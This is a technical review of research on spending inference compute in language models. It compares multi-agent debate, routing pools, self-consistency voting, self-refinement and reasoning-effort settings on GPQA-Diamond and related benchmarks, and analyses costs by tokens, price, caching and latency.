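*AgentsNet* (2025) found that the performance of networks running on Gemini 2.0 Flash fell steadily to near zero as they grew from 20 agents to 100. This is weak evidence against using large teams on science questions. The agents had to coordinate with one another, for example by electing a leader, and such tasks become harder as the network grows, whereas a GPQA question stays the same however many agents work on it.

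The most relevant result for difficult academic questions comes from *MonoScale* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A model called a router splits each question into subtasks and assigns them to agents from a pool. The agents have different descriptions and different tools, such as academic database search or software for algebra and calculus. Accuracy rose with the size of the pool on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written to be harder than GPQA.

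| Agents in the pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11.70% |
| 5 | 15.59% |
| 7 | 18.71% |
| 10 | 19.88% |
| 20 | 23.4% |

The ten agents added in the last step all ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the improvement may come from a stronger model rather than a larger pool. The improvement is also fairly small. The percentages match whole numbers out of 513 questions, which would mean correct answers rose from 102 to 120. By the paired formula, that rise is significant only if one system was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 85 questions.

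The gain from three agents to seven is larger, and it came before the pool included an agent that could consult a stronger reasoning model. But the added agents brought new tools, including the academic search, which would change the test if it were allowed on GPQA-Diamond. The scores are also weak evidence about compute, because the router doesn't use every agent on every question.

A larger pool helps only if the router can choose well among the agents. For each new agent, Shao and colleagues ran about 50 practice tasks four times each, then gave the router notes on when to use the agent and when to avoid it. This cost about $19.50 per agent. On GAIA, a test of AI assistants, growing the pool from three agents to ten raised accuracy from 44.8% to 55.2% with the notes and lowered it to 42.4% without them. With only the advice on when to use each agent, accuracy at ten agents was 40.0%, so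 the gain depended on the warnings too. A stronger router did not remove the problem. Without notes, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60.6% with three agents, 65.5% with five and 52.7% with seven.

### Tasks that divide into parts

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of single agents and teams. It covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure on six benchmarks, in which agents use tools for tasks such as browsing the web, analysing companies and fixing software. Averaged over all team structures and tasks, teams performed 0.3% worse than a single agent, but the results for individual tasks ranged from a gain of 80.8% to a loss of 70.0%.

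The large gain came on financial analysis, where the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1% when a coordinator assigned parts of the task to other agents and combined their findings. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news, and neither needed the other's results to begin. The large loss came on Plancraft, a test of planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. All four team structures did worse than a single agent, which looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. The teams divided this short sequence among several agents and used much of their budget on messages.

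Larger teams did not always do better. In tests with one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's debating teams did best with fewer. Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams tend to lose accuracy once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B already scores about 50% on GPQA-Diamond, so by this estimate a team would tend to do worse than the model alone. But the threshold comes from very different tasks, and the statistical effect behind it was no longer significant under the study's stricter checks.

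An agent in these benchmarks has to gather information and react to what it finds, while a GPQA question gives the model everything at the start. Kim and colleagues exclude tests such as MMLU for this reason. They suggest that teams do better on such tests because voting can correct errors that would otherwise build up over a long task. Their "independent" teams should not count as evidence on self-consistency, since these teams joined the agents' outputs together without voting.

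The contrast between finance and Minecraft is still informative. A GPQA chemistry question may ask for the product of a three-step synthesis, where each step depends on the one before. Giving each step to a different specialist would save no time and could lose information between them. Recruiting makes more sense if each expert attempts the whole question, but then their answers are close to ordinary samples from one model, and the pipeline mainly adds an evaluator.

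## The case for spending the compute on one model

Dividing a problem among agents can lose information, so an alternative is to give one agent the whole problem and the whole compute budget. That budget can go toward a longer chain of thought or a better model.

Choosing a better model makes the largest difference. In the Vals AI records, Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 93.94% on GPQA-Diamond with about 3,950 tokens per question, while Llama 3.3 70B scores 50% with 1,800. None of the voting or team methods described so far added more than about eight points on this test. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, so the computation per token may differ greatly between the two models. But Wunderlich and colleagues' results with Llama also support choosing a better model, since a single answer from the 70B model beat every team of 8B models.

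### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared running a given model as one agent with running it as five kinds of team. Both had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. The limit excludes prompts and final answers, which favours the teams because their agents have to read one another's messages.

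The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70B Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two tests of multi-hop questions, where you need the answer to one step to look up the next. Tran and Kiela used only the four-step questions from MuSiQue.

In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, a different agent handles each step, and another agent writes the final answer. The subtask team works on separate parts of the question in parallel. In the roles team, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work on the whole question. In the debate, two agents criticise each other's answers and a judge picks one. In the ensemble, a judge picks from several independent answers, whereas self-consistency, which the study did not test, takes the most common answer.

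The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two tests.

| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
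| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single agent leads at every limit above 100 tokens, but at 10,000 the roles team is only 0.3 points behind. The teams catch up by using more of the tokens they are allowed. At the highest limit, with Qwen3 on FRAMES, the single agent stopped after an average of 1,307 tokens and scored 26.3%. The ensemble got the same score with 5,571 tokens, and the roles team scored 27.1% with 4,850.

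Tran and Kiela also counted the MuSiQue questions that only one of two methods got right, which allows a paired comparison. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent got 124 of the 1,175 questions right that the sequential team got wrong, and the team got 72 right that the single agent got wrong. The single agent therefore led by 4.4 percentage points, plus or minus 2.3. With Qwen3 it led by 3.1 points, plus or minus 2.1. Its advantage over the sequential team is therefore unlikely to be chance.

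The sequential team with Gemini considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent. Sometimes this helped it find an answer that the single agent never considered. But on 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the team wrote the correct answer in its reasoning and did not give it as its final answer.

The main exception to the single agent's lead is Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue. At a limit of 5,000, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%. Much of debate's advantage may therefore come from getting Gemini to think longer, which a prompt can also do.

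### Faults in Gemini's token limits

Google's interface treats the thinking budget as a guide, so Gemini can exceed it or stop well short. On FRAMES, at a nominal limit of 100 tokens, the sequential team with Gemini 2.5 Pro used 281 thinking tokens by the interface's count, and the single agent used 84. The team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%. This unequal token use inflates the teams' apparent advantage at 100 tokens. Debate's average lead over the single agent was 8.0 points across all four models, but only 2.2 points with Qwen3 and the Llama model, which kept to the limit.

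The reported counts are also hard to check. At a limit of 10,000 tokens, the interface reported an average of 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent on MuSiQue, but the visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens, almost the same as at a limit of 1,000. Gemini may do reasoning that the interface counts but doesn't show, in which case the visible text understates the compute. Tran and Kiela therefore compared methods by requested token limit, which is reproducible but doesn't guarantee equal compute.

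### The information-theoretic argument

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that a team passes on. If the team produces *M* from *C* alone, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. It follows that the best possible predictor with access to *C* is at least as accurate as the best one with access only to *M*, because it could always write the same messages and make the same decision from them.

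The argument assumes the messages contain no outside information, so it doesn't cover a team that uses a search tool or a second model with different knowledge. It also assumes the agent reading the messages cannot see the rest of *C*, but agents in most teams can at least reread the question.

The most doubtful assumption is that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. The same reasoning would show that voting can't beat an ideal reader of the question, since the samples depend only on the question and randomness. Voting helps in practice because one sample from a real model is far from ideal. The inequality shows how passing messages can lose information, but not which method will be more accurate with a real model.

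A team may do better than a single agent if the agent uses its context badly enough. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging Qwen3's reasoning before it gave an answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led the sequential team, 24.3% to 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team led 22.5% to 20.0%. The single agent stayed ahead when they added 30 irrelevant sentences to the reasoning.

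### From multi-hop questions to science questions

A team that divides a multi-step GPQA question, such as the chemical synthesis mentioned earlier, among its agents risks the same losses as the sequential team. GPQA questions are also short, so a single agent is unlikely to face anything close to the damage needed for the team to outperform it.

Tran and Kiela's results apply less to voting and debate on GPQA, because they used a judge to handle the free-text answers in FRAMES and MuSiQue. The most important difference between the tests may be how much reasoning the questions need. A model that doesn't know a fact gains little from thinking longer, which may be why the single agent's accuracy hardly rose after 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens per GPQA-Diamond answer, so a 1,000-token limit would cut most answers short.

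### Accuracy and reasoning effort

Many recent models let the user choose how much they reason. *s1* (2025) and other early work that year did this by intervening as the model wrote. The program can end the reasoning at a set length, or stop the model from finishing and add the word "Wait" so that it continues (*Continually self-improving AI*, 2026). Asking the model for a specific number of tokens failed in *s1* because models could not count them.

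Developers now train models to follow an effort setting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how this works for one model. During training, the prompt includes an effort level *b* from 1 to 100, and the model loses reward in proportion to the length of its reasoning, up to a maximum. The penalty per token is proportional to

*k*(*b*) = *k*₀ × exp( −(*b* − *b*ₘᵢₙ)/*τ* )

where *k*₀ is the penalty at the lowest training level, *b*ₘᵢₙ, and *τ* controls how quickly it falls. At high effort, the model can reason at length without losing much reward. Users choose between low, high and max, which correspond to levels 50, 75 and 100.

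The next table shows how reasoning effort affects scores on GPQA-Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The scores come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek's lowest setting turns reasoning off.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond, lowest | Middle | Highest | HLE, lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 10.9% |
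| gpt-oss-120b | 67.1% | 73.1% | 80.1% | 5.2% | 8.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71.2% | 87.4% | 88.1% | 8.1% | 29.4% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.9% | 89.1% | 90.1% | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |

Turning reasoning on raised both DeepSeek models' GPQA-Diamond scores by 16.2 points, about twice the largest gain Komiyama and colleagues found from voting over an unlimited number of sampled answers. For gpt-oss-20b, a single answer at the highest reasoning effort scores almost the same as their unlimited vote.

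A larger model can also be a good use of compute. At each effort level, gpt-oss-120b scores 7 to 10 points higher than gpt-oss-20b. It has six times as many parameters and needs far more memory, but according to *Medmarks* (2026), it activates only about 5 billion of them per token, compared with 4 billion for the smaller model. The arithmetic per token therefore increases much less than the parameter count.

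More thinking effort helps most clearly on difficult questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b on 160 problems at low and high effort. High effort raised accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third that people found hardest, but made no clear difference on the easiest.

Harder science tests also leave more room for improvement. In *FrontierScience*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 original problems written by olympiad medallists and open-ended research tasks written by scientists. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the olympiad problems and from 18% to 25% on the research tasks. However, OpenAI's older o3 did slightly worse on the research tasks at high effort than at medium.

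### Where longer reasoning stops helping

On GPQA-Diamond, the strongest models gain almost nothing from the last increase in effort. DeepSeek raised the context limit from 128,000 tokens to 384,000 between its middle and highest settings, and its two models answered only one or two more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.2 points lower at its "max" setting than at "xhigh", a difference of less than one question.

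Forcing a model to continue after it would normally stop can make it less accurate. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three small models on mathematics problems. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. The models' answers also became more varied. Ghosal and colleagues think this explains both changes, because some variety can move a model away from a wrong answer, but too much also moves it away from right ones. These models had not been trained to use the extra "Wait" prompts, so the decline is weak evidence against higher effort settings in models trained for them.

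In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and must answer how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. The researchers found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

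Hard questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, so a correlation between length and errors doesn't show that longer reasoning reduces accuracy. *Medmarks* found that the gpt-oss models spend more tokens on medical questions they get wrong, yet both models did better at high effort than at medium. Comparing a model's long and short answers to the same question partly controls for difficulty, but an answer may still be long because the model ran into trouble. On Gema and colleagues' logic puzzles, o3-mini's longer answers were less accurate than its shorter ones, yet raising its effort setting improved accuracy.

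### Self-refinement

Self-refinement uses the least compute of any way to add a sequential step without changing the effort setting, but it usually did worse than a single answer in the experiments described earlier.

A short calculation shows why this can easily happen. Suppose a model answers a fraction *s* of questions correctly. When it revises, it corrects a wrong answer with probability *f* and spoils a right one with probability *h*. Its new accuracy is

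*s* + (1 − *s*)*f* − *sh*

which is an improvement only if *f*/*h* is greater than *s*/(1 − *s*). A model that starts at 64% must correct wrong answers at 1.8 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. At 90%, it must do so at nine times the rate, because it has far more right answers to spoil.

Suppose each revision corrects a fraction *f* of a model's wrong answers and makes a fraction *h* of its right answers wrong. If *f* and *h* stay the same, repeated revisions bring accuracy towards *f*/(*f* + *h*), whatever the starting point. With *f* at 20% and *h* at 15%, a model that starts at 64% accuracy drops to 61.6% after one revision and eventually approaches 57.1%.

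Outside feedback, such as the results of running a program, helps by showing which answers need to change. GPQA questions rarely come with such feedback, and tools may not provide much of a check either. At low reasoning effort, tools raised gpt-oss-120b's score on the 2024 AIME from 56.3% to 75.4%, but its GPQA-Diamond score only from 67.1% to 68.1%.

### One long chain or several short ones

Repeated revision can still beat a vote among many short answers. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, compared the two on GPQA-Diamond with five open models. One method drew three, six or nine independent answers of up to 4,096 tokens each. The other made a series of attempts within the same total token limit, each building on the reasoning before it, and combined their answers in a weighted vote.

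The sequential method scored higher in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and its average gain across all 15 was 4.5 points. Without Qwen3-235B, which had by far the largest gains, the average is 2.5 points. But the 4,096-token limit probably hurt the independent answers more. A sequential attempt that runs out of space can continue in the next step, while an unfinished independent answer may not be counted in the vote. With nine independent answers, gpt-oss-20b scored 57.0%, well below the 66.0% that OpenAI reports for one answer at medium effort.

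Other studies disagree about whether voting or a longer chain makes better use of tokens. In *L1* (2025), which tested small mathematics models trained to control their output length, voting was almost always less accurate than a longer chain with the same number of tokens. *Scaling over Scaling* (2025) found the opposite with 1.5B- and 7B-parameter models. Voting over 32 samples raised the 7B model's GPQA score from 41.9% to 56.6%, and the 1.5B model's from 21.3% to 39.4%. The 1.5B model started below the 25% expected from guessing, so many of its single answers may have been unfinished or unreadable, and voting would make up for those.

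Training seems to explain part of the disagreement. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that longer chains of thought helped less in models without specific training in long reasoning, such as Llama 3.1 8B.

### The advantage of parallel samples

A longer chain takes more time, even when it makes better use of tokens. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) therefore reports two token counts, the total and the number in the longest chain that must run in sequence. Qwen3-8B writes about 9,500 tokens per answer on GPQA-Diamond, so eight parallel answers of that length would total 76,000 tokens, but the longest chain would still be 9,500.

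*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* measured 22.7 tokens per second for one chain from a 32B model. At that speed, a chain of 76,000 tokens would take 56 minutes, while eight parallel answers totaling the same length could finish in about seven minutes if the hardware can run them without slowing down. Parallel samples can therefore be more accurate under a strict time limit simply because the model can write more tokens.

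Parallel samples can also add accuracy after a single chain has stopped improving. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested this on competitive programming with a model trained to check and refine its solutions. At 160,000 tokens per problem, sequential refinement scored about 49% and parallel solutions about 45%. Refinement alone levelled off at about 55%, but 16 parallel threads with 16 rounds each reached about 61%. A single attempt scored about 34%, and the combined method used more than 120 times as many tokens, or 7.6 million per problem.

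## Does the ranking depend on how compute is counted?

The studies described so far limit or count compute in different ways. Tran and Kiela limited thinking tokens, Yang and colleagues limited the number of answers, and Wunderlich and colleagues estimated running time. Debate requires models to process far more input than self-consistency does, so any measure that gives input little weight makes debate look better.

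### One question counted several ways

Suppose a question is 300 tokens long and each answer is 600. Self-consistency with eight independent samples generates 4,800 tokens and reads the question eight times, for a total of 7,200 tokens. A debate with four agents and two rounds also generates eight answers, or 4,800 tokens. In the first round, the agents read only the question, for a total of 1,200 tokens. In the second, each agent reads the question and all four first-round answers, including its own, for 2,700 tokens per agent. The debate therefore uses 16,800 tokens, 2.33 times as many as self-consistency.

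If writing a token costs *w* times as much as reading one, the debate costs

(*w* + 2.5) / (*w* + 0.5)

times as much as the vote. OpenAI charges five times as much for output as for input with GPT-6 Astra, which brings the ratio down to 1.36. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol costs a fifth as much for both, so the ratio is the same.

Prompt caching can further lower the price of reading. The provider stores the results of processing a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. For GPT-6 Astra, storing a million tokens costs $12.50 and reusing them costs $1, compared with $10 for reading them normally. The saving in a debate depends on the order of the text. If all four agents receive the question and the four answers in the same order, the provider can store that text once and reuse it for the other three agents. If each agent sees its own answer first, the prompts differ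 after the question, so only the question can be reused.

| Measure | Eight samples | Debate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 4,800 | 4,800 | 1.00 |
| Total tokens | 7,200 | 16,800 | 2.33 |
| Price without caching | 26.4 cents | 36.0 cents | 1.36 |
| Price with caching, same order for all agents | 24.6 cents | 28.3 cents | 1.15 |
| Price with caching, own answer first | 24.6 cents | 34.2 cents | 1.39 |

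In the last row, caching makes debate slightly more expensive relative to the vote, because each method saves 1.8 cents on the question and that is a larger share of the vote's price. Anthropic charges the same input and output prices for Claude Mythos 5.1 but only $0.25 per million reused tokens, which lowers the best case from 1.15 to 1.13.

A cache can't reuse an answer's stored values when the text before it changes, because each token's values depend on everything before it. *KVCOMM* (2025) tries to solve this by adjusting the stored values to fit the new context. *PrefillShare* (2026) uses one shared module to process the common text for several differently trained models, though those models need extra training to use its results. If a system processed each piece of shared text only once, the debate in the example would process 7,500 tokens and the vote 5,100.

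Anthropic's batch service halves the price of input, output and cached text alike, so it leaves the ratio between debate and voting unchanged. Batching on the hardware, where a processor generates many answers at once, does change the ratio. Wunderlich and colleagues assumed batches of 16, at which writing a token takes about 12.5 times as long as reading one, so the debate takes 1.15 times as long as the vote. Larger batches spread the transfer of the model's weights over more answers, which reduces the time spent writing each token relative to reading one. By the same formulas, the debate takes 1.55 times as long as the vote with a batch of 64, and 2.33 times as long with a batch of about 200.

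The designer of a debate can also reduce how much the agents read. *When Debate Helps* (2026) shows each agent its own previous answer and shortened versions of the other agents' answers. If the shortened versions were 100 tokens each, the total in the example would fall to 10,800, or 1.5 times the vote's. Reading adds proportionally even less when a reasoning model shares only its answer. If each agent writes 9,500 tokens, as Qwen3-8B does on GPQA-Diamond, but passes on only a 600-token answer, the debate uses only 12% more tokens in total than the vote.

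Counting more compute for a debate affects the comparison only to the extent that voting would gain accuracy from the same budget. The debate's 16,800 tokens equal 18 voting samples, and its uncached price would buy 10. On GPQA-Diamond, most of the gain from voting seems to come within the first eight samples, so ten more would probably add little. Counting reading tokens can therefore double a debate's apparent compute without changing the accuracy comparison much.

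### Measured costs with 23 small models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the September 2026 study of 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, measured compute use directly. It compared debates among three agents over three rounds with votes over nine samples from the same model, on the same 100 questions. The table shows accuracy averaged over the 23 models.

| Test | Single answer | Debate | Vote over nine samples |
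|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on every test except arithmetic, where most models already scored close to 100%. It did not clearly beat the vote on any test. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the vote led debate by 2.3 points, a statistically significant difference. On GPQA-Diamond, the vote led by 0.6 points, with an interval from a 2.2-point lead for the vote to a 1.0-point lead for debate.

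On average, across a set of tasks that excludes GPQA-Diamond and includes biography writing, debate generated 1.06 times as many tokens as the vote. It used 3.4 times as many in total, because it processed about ten times as many input tokens, and it took 1.6 times as long on a workstation with two graphics cards. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, debate would cost roughly 1.7 times as much by these figures. Changing the measure therefore doesn't put debate ahead of the vote here, since debate only ties even on generated tokens, the measure most favorable to it.

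The debates corrected many errors. Mixed-model teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and single-model teams overturned 42.9%. Agents also changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse. But six fresh samples can also overturn a three-answer majority, and on these tests they helped at least as much as six revised answers.

The third round was a particularly poor use of tokens. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, average accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, but only to 87.4% after three. By the formula given earlier, the third round raises the number of answers read from 9 to 27.

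*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found a similar difference in token use between debate and agents that revised their own answers in isolation. On MMLU-Hard, debates with three small models used 2.2 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the isolated agents and scored 2.7 to 6.0 points lower.

### How token limits can bias the comparison

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* initially found that debate beat the vote on GPQA-Diamond, by four points in a pilot with seven models and by 3.2 points with all 23. The researchers then noticed that their software had limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 thinking tokens instead of 40,960. The lower limit hurt the vote more, because many samples ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, whereas debate agents in later rounds could settle on an answer they had read. With the full limit, the vote's accuracy rose by up to 34 points for individual models, and debate's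 lead disappeared.

With the correct limits, debate wrote only about 0.6 times as many tokens as the vote on GPQA-Diamond, because agents that had read other answers reached conclusions sooner. Debate was the more efficient method on this test if only generated tokens are counted. If a written token counts five times as much as a read one, reading about two tokens for every token the vote wrote cancels the saving. Long transcripts can easily exceed that. With three reasoning agents, the prompts in the third round reached 100,000 to 112,000 tokens.

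Such transcripts caused the opposite error elsewhere in the study. Five reasoning models ran with context windows (the most text a model can handle at once) of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. When debates filled these windows, the agents had no room to write and returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. Qwen3.5-27B scored 24% on GPQA-Diamond with a 16,000-token window and 82% with a 131,000-token one. Across the study's main tests, debate trailed a matched vote by 1.84 points before the researchers enlarged the windows and by 0.06 afterwards.

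### The token-budget theory

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, developed a theory of what happens when reading takes up room that an agent needs for thinking. Suppose each agent has a window of *W* tokens for reading and writing together. The question takes *q* tokens, fixed overhead takes *c*, and each message from another agent takes *m*. In a debate with *n* agents, the room left to think is

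*g* = *W* − *q* − *c* − (*n* − 1)*m*

An agent's accuracy depends on this room. If the agent has much less than a typical solution needs, it almost never reaches an answer, and beyond a certain length extra room makes little difference. Nguyen and colleagues describe this with an S-shaped curve,

*β*(*g*) = *p*ₘₐₓ × *φ*(*g*), where *φ*(*g*) = *g*^*κ* / (*g*^*κ* + *g*₀^*κ*)

*p*ₘₐₓ is the agent's accuracy with no token limit, *g*₀ is the token limit at which it reaches half that accuracy, and *κ* sets how steep the curve is. The curve was fitted without running any debates, using a single agent's answers cut off at seven lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens.

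What matters for a vote is the correct answer's edge over the strongest wrong one. If a fraction *d* of wrong answers fall on the most popular wrong option, this edge is

*δ* = *β* − (1 − *β*)*d*

As explained earlier, more votes help only if the edge is positive.

The best team size maximises *δ*√*n*ₑ, where *n*ₑ is the effective team size, the number of independent agents that would provide as much information as the actual team. Adding an agent increases *n*ₑ, though by less each time, and leaves each agent less compute for reasoning.

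The next table applies these formulas to Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro with a 2,000-token window. Nguyen and colleagues measured a ceiling of 49.9% for this model and found that about 60% of its wrong answers were the most popular wrong option. They set the message length at 320 tokens.

| Agents | Room to think | Accuracy per agent | Edge, in points | *δ*√*n*ₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,678 | 49.6% | 19.3 | 0.19 |
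| 2 | 1,358 | 49.2% | 18.7 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1,038 | 47.9% | 16.7 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 718 | 43.0% | 8.9 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 398 | 20.7% | −26.9 | −0.33 |

Two agents work best here, and three do nearly as well. With five, half of each agent's solutions need more room than it has, and the group is likely to choose a wrong answer. A larger window would make room for more agents.

Independent samples don't read other answers, so each one keeps the full 1,678 tokens. For debate to beat a vote with the same number of agents, reading has to raise the accuracy ceiling by enough to make up for the lost room. If it raises the ceiling by Δ*p*, the condition is

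Δ*p* × *φ*(*g*) > *p*ₘₐₓ × [*φ*(*g*ᵥ) − *φ*(*g*)]

where *g*ᵥ is the room each independent sample has. In the example, reading would have to raise the ceiling by more than 0.4 points with two agents, 1.7 with three and 7.6 with four. With five agents it would have to rise by 70 points, which is impossible from a starting point of 49.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether reading another agent's answer raises the ceiling by giving agents 2,048 tokens of room whether or not they read one. On MMLU-Pro, reading one answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 3.8 points and raised Falcon3-7B's by 4.1. By these figures, debate with Qwen could never beat voting, but debate with Falcon could if the window were large enough.

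The theory makes simplifications that could affect its conclusions. It treats a model's average accuracy as its chance of being right on every question, although real tests mix questions where voting raises accuracy and questions where voting lowers it. It also counts compute for reading in every round of a debate, including the first, when there is nothing to read yet. An actual system could let agents think at length in the first round and shorten their answers before passing them on.

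### The 980 matched settings

Nguyen and colleagues compared voting and debate with five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH-500, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. They used seven windows, from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens, and groups of two to eight samples or agents, for a total of 980 settings. In each setting, they used as many samples for voting as agents for debate, but each agent also revised its answer once, so debate produced twice as many answers.

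Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the settings. In paired tests, self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the rest. If the two methods were equally good, debate would be significantly better by chance in about 2.5% of the tests at the usual 5% level.

Many of these settings are impractical for debate. With eight agents and a 1,200-token window, for example, the messages alone exceed the window, so the experiment gave each agent the minimum of 64 tokens to think. Based on average question lengths, about a fifth of the 980 settings fall to this minimum. If they were excluded, self-consistency would still match or beat debate in at least 91% of the remaining settings and lead significantly in at least 45%.

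The size of the gap depends much more on these extreme settings. Averaged over all of them, self-consistency scored 69.3%, a single agent 64.5% and debate 55.0%. When both methods used the best group size for debate in each window, self-consistency scored 69.4% and debate 67.8%. Most of debate's apparent deficit therefore came from using too many agents for the window, which users can avoid.

The gap also closes as the window grows. When each method used its own best group size with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the two were within a point of each other from 6,000 to 32,000 tokens. The theory predicts this because a few messages take up only a small share of a large window.

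The theory also predicted good group sizes in advance. The sizes it predicted scored on average 1.4 points below the best size tested, while the methods that had to run trial debates on the same token budget fell 2.7 to 7.4 points short. The theory is most useful when windows are small. At 6,500 tokens, using all eight agents did slightly better, coming within 0.6 points of the best result, compared with 1.0 for the predicted size.

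None of the tests was GPQA-Diamond, and the models typically wrote only a few hundred tokens per answer. A reasoning model would have the same problem even with a much larger context window. Suppose Qwen3-8B needs 9,500 tokens per answer and has a 32,000-token window. If each agent received the others' full reasoning, three agents would have about 12,700 tokens each left for their own answers, and four would have only 3,200 each. If each agent received only 600-token answers from the others, even eight agents would have more than 27,000 tokens each.

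### Why Wunderlich and colleagues found the opposite order

Wunderlich and colleagues found debate and mixture-of-agents more accurate than self-consistency at similar compute. Each agent had a separate context, so reading other agents' output added to the running time but didn't shorten any agent's answer. In the token-budget theory, this corresponds to setting *m* to zero, which removes the penalty for adding agents.

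Separate contexts explain why debate stops losing, but for debate to win, reading other agents' answers must still make the agents more accurate, because with *m* at zero the condition above reduces to Δ*p* > 0. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* gave its agents enough room in the corrected runs and found a tie on most tests. Debate's small lead over self-consistency in the Wunderlich experiment could be chance, or the 70B model used there may make better use of other agents' answers than models of 3 to 12 billion parameters do.

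The rest of the disagreement is about compute. The following table compares three of their configurations with self-consistency's best setting, which uses ten samples and reaches 68.7% accuracy. Compute is given as a multiple of what ten samples use, again for 300-token questions and 600-token answers.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Generated tokens | Total tokens | Price, without caching | Estimated time |
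|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% | 0.80 | 1.87 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 3 proposers, 2 layers | 70.1% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Mixture-of-agents, 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% | 1.60 | 5.27 | 2.60 | 2.02 |

Debate uses fewer generated tokens and less estimated time than ten samples, but it uses more total tokens and costs more. Whether it belongs on the Pareto front can therefore depend entirely on the measure. The small mixture-of-agents uses less than ten samples on all four measures. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-agents, and their results provide little evidence against it, since only the last of its four calls reads other answers.

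Separate contexts are the more realistic assumption for someone who pays for a large hosted model. OpenAI lets GPT-6 Astra read up to 922,000 tokens and write up to 128,000, so including a few short answers in the prompt doesn't reduce the space for the model's own answer. This user would naturally measure compute by price, and a small debate costs only modestly more than a vote, so even a small gain in accuracy could justify the difference.

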